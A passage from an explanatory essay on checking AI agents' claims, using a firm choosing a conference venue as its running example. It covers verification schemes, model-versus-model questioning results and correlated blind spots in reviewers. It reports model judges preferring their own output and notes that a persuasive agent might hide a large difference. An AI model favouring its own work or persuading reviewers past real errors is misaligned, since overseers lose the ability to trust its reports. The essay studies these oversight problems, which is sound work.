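A careless person needs hardly any extra checks to keep out false claims, but may reject most of the true ones. Adding checks makes them reject even more true claims. The firm would do better to make each check easier, for instance by putting the two sets of figures side by side.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one big one. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who multiplies two tables in full gets it right 93.8% of the time, so a false answer could get through 6.2% of the time. Five smaller checks with the same total effort reduce that to 3.3% and accept a true answer at least 91% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assumed these error rates, and the full multiplication would meet the same accuracy targets if it were somewhat easier. No one has yet tested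 the scheme on people.

A judge needs many more checks when each one is unlikely to expose an error. To confirm that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, an organiser could check one at random each time. If only one requirement is broken, a correct check has a 1% chance of finding it. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 checks in a row without finding a problem to get the risk of missing it down to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far less work.

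The claim that no venue is better than Harbour Hall has the same problem here as it did with random sampling. The scheme is therefore better for confirming that a chosen plan has no mistakes than for showing that no other plan is better.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questions another, a method with no guaranteed error rates. On 198 questions from GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones without a change. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair did better on the same harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. A judge that is reliable on moderately hard questions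 may be useless on harder ones, and a user can't detect this from its verdicts alone.

### When the parts are still matters of judgement

The scheme works only for claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements, which rules out claims like "this room is pleasant" and much of legal strategy. The firm could try splitting such a question into smaller ones, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the smaller questions may still be matters of judgement.

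Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. Part of that question might be how much researchers can learn about a much larger model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed small one, and experts could disagree about that too. Part of judging a legal strategy might be predicting how a particular witness will come across in court.

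Their other objection is that the errors in the parts are correlated. Ten research papers may support the same conclusion because they share an assumption, and if it is false, all ten are wrong. Agents with the same training are likely to share mistakes, and so are human reviewers. Training on human approval makes this worse because the errors that survive are those reviewers tend to miss.

Adding more checks helps little when they share a blind spot, as when all the challengers miss the same venues. If 10% of errors rest on an assumption that the agent and the reviewer share, even a thousand checks will miss those errors.

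Both objections have partial answers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true in safety research. The parts are probably easier to judge when the question is about a venue's atmosphere. An office manager can judge the daylight, the noise and the state of the furniture in a short visit, although someone still has to decide how much each matters.

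The proofs by Zhang and colleagues don't require the checks to be independent. Each check only has to keep its minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever happened in the earlier ones. This helps when the chance comes from tossing coins, but not when there is a shared blind spot, because the reviewer then has no chance of doing the relevant check correctly and the guarantee no longer applies.

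Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing oversight methods on questions that are easy for an expert but hard for everyone else. A firm that often compares legal strategies could do this on a small scale. It could have a non-lawyer judge 20 old cases part by part, with an agent's help, and then ask an experienced lawyer how many of the non-lawyer's conclusions were sound.

### Letting an agent grade its own choice

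There is good reason not to let an agent judge its own choice, even though it is the most readily available judge. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Elasky and colleagues mention earlier research that found the same bias in model judges, along with a preference for longer answers and for answers in certain positions.

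If the firm asks an agent to compare its case for Harbour Hall with a rival's, the agent is partly grading its own writing, because it wrote both the description of the hall and the case for choosing it. It might still favour the hall less than it would favour an essay it had written, because it didn't create the hall.

The agent's approval of an option is weak evidence that it is the best if the agent would probably approve it either way. Suppose the firm thinks there is an even chance that Harbour Hall is the best choice. If the agent would still recommend the hall 95% of the time when it is the best and 80% of the time when it isn't, its recommendation raises the chance only from 50% to 54%.

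The firm would do better to have a different model compare the two venues, because a copy of the same model may recognise the author even with the names removed. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues. Both descriptions should be in the same format, with no sign of who wrote them. The firm should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and ignore the verdict if it changes. The firm can also test the judge with a few pairs in which it already knows that the agent's choice is worse.

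### From a correct answer to the best one

These experiments mostly test whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. To refute a claim that Harbour Hall is the best venue, someone first has to find a better one, and the judge then has to recognise it. If a challenger finds a better venue half the time and the judge recognises it 80% of the time, they expose a false claim only 40% of the time. A perfect judge would raise that only to 50%. The firm may therefore gain more from a wider search than from a better judge.

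A fallible judge can also reject the best option, a problem that doesn't arise when the firm compares prices. Suppose Harbour Hall is the best venue, and a judge who chooses wrongly 10% of the time compares it with each of ten others. If the errors are independent, Harbour Hall wins all ten comparisons only 35% of the time. If three judges decide each comparison by majority vote, the figure rises to 75%, though judges who share a bias would help less. So one lost comparison doesn't disprove the agent's claim the way finding a lower price would.

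The firm will lose little from some of these mistakes, because a judge is probably most likely to go wrong when two rooms are almost equally good. But relying on this is risky. Some students gave up answers they had been 95% sure of, so a persuasive agent may be able to hide a large difference too.

The firm can rely less on judgement by leaving it until last. It can first narrow the list by dates, access and price, keeping only the venues within $150 of the cheapest. The office manager can then visit three of them without reading the agent's recommendation. The manager can judge which of the three has the best atmosphere, but not whether a venue nobody visited has a better one.
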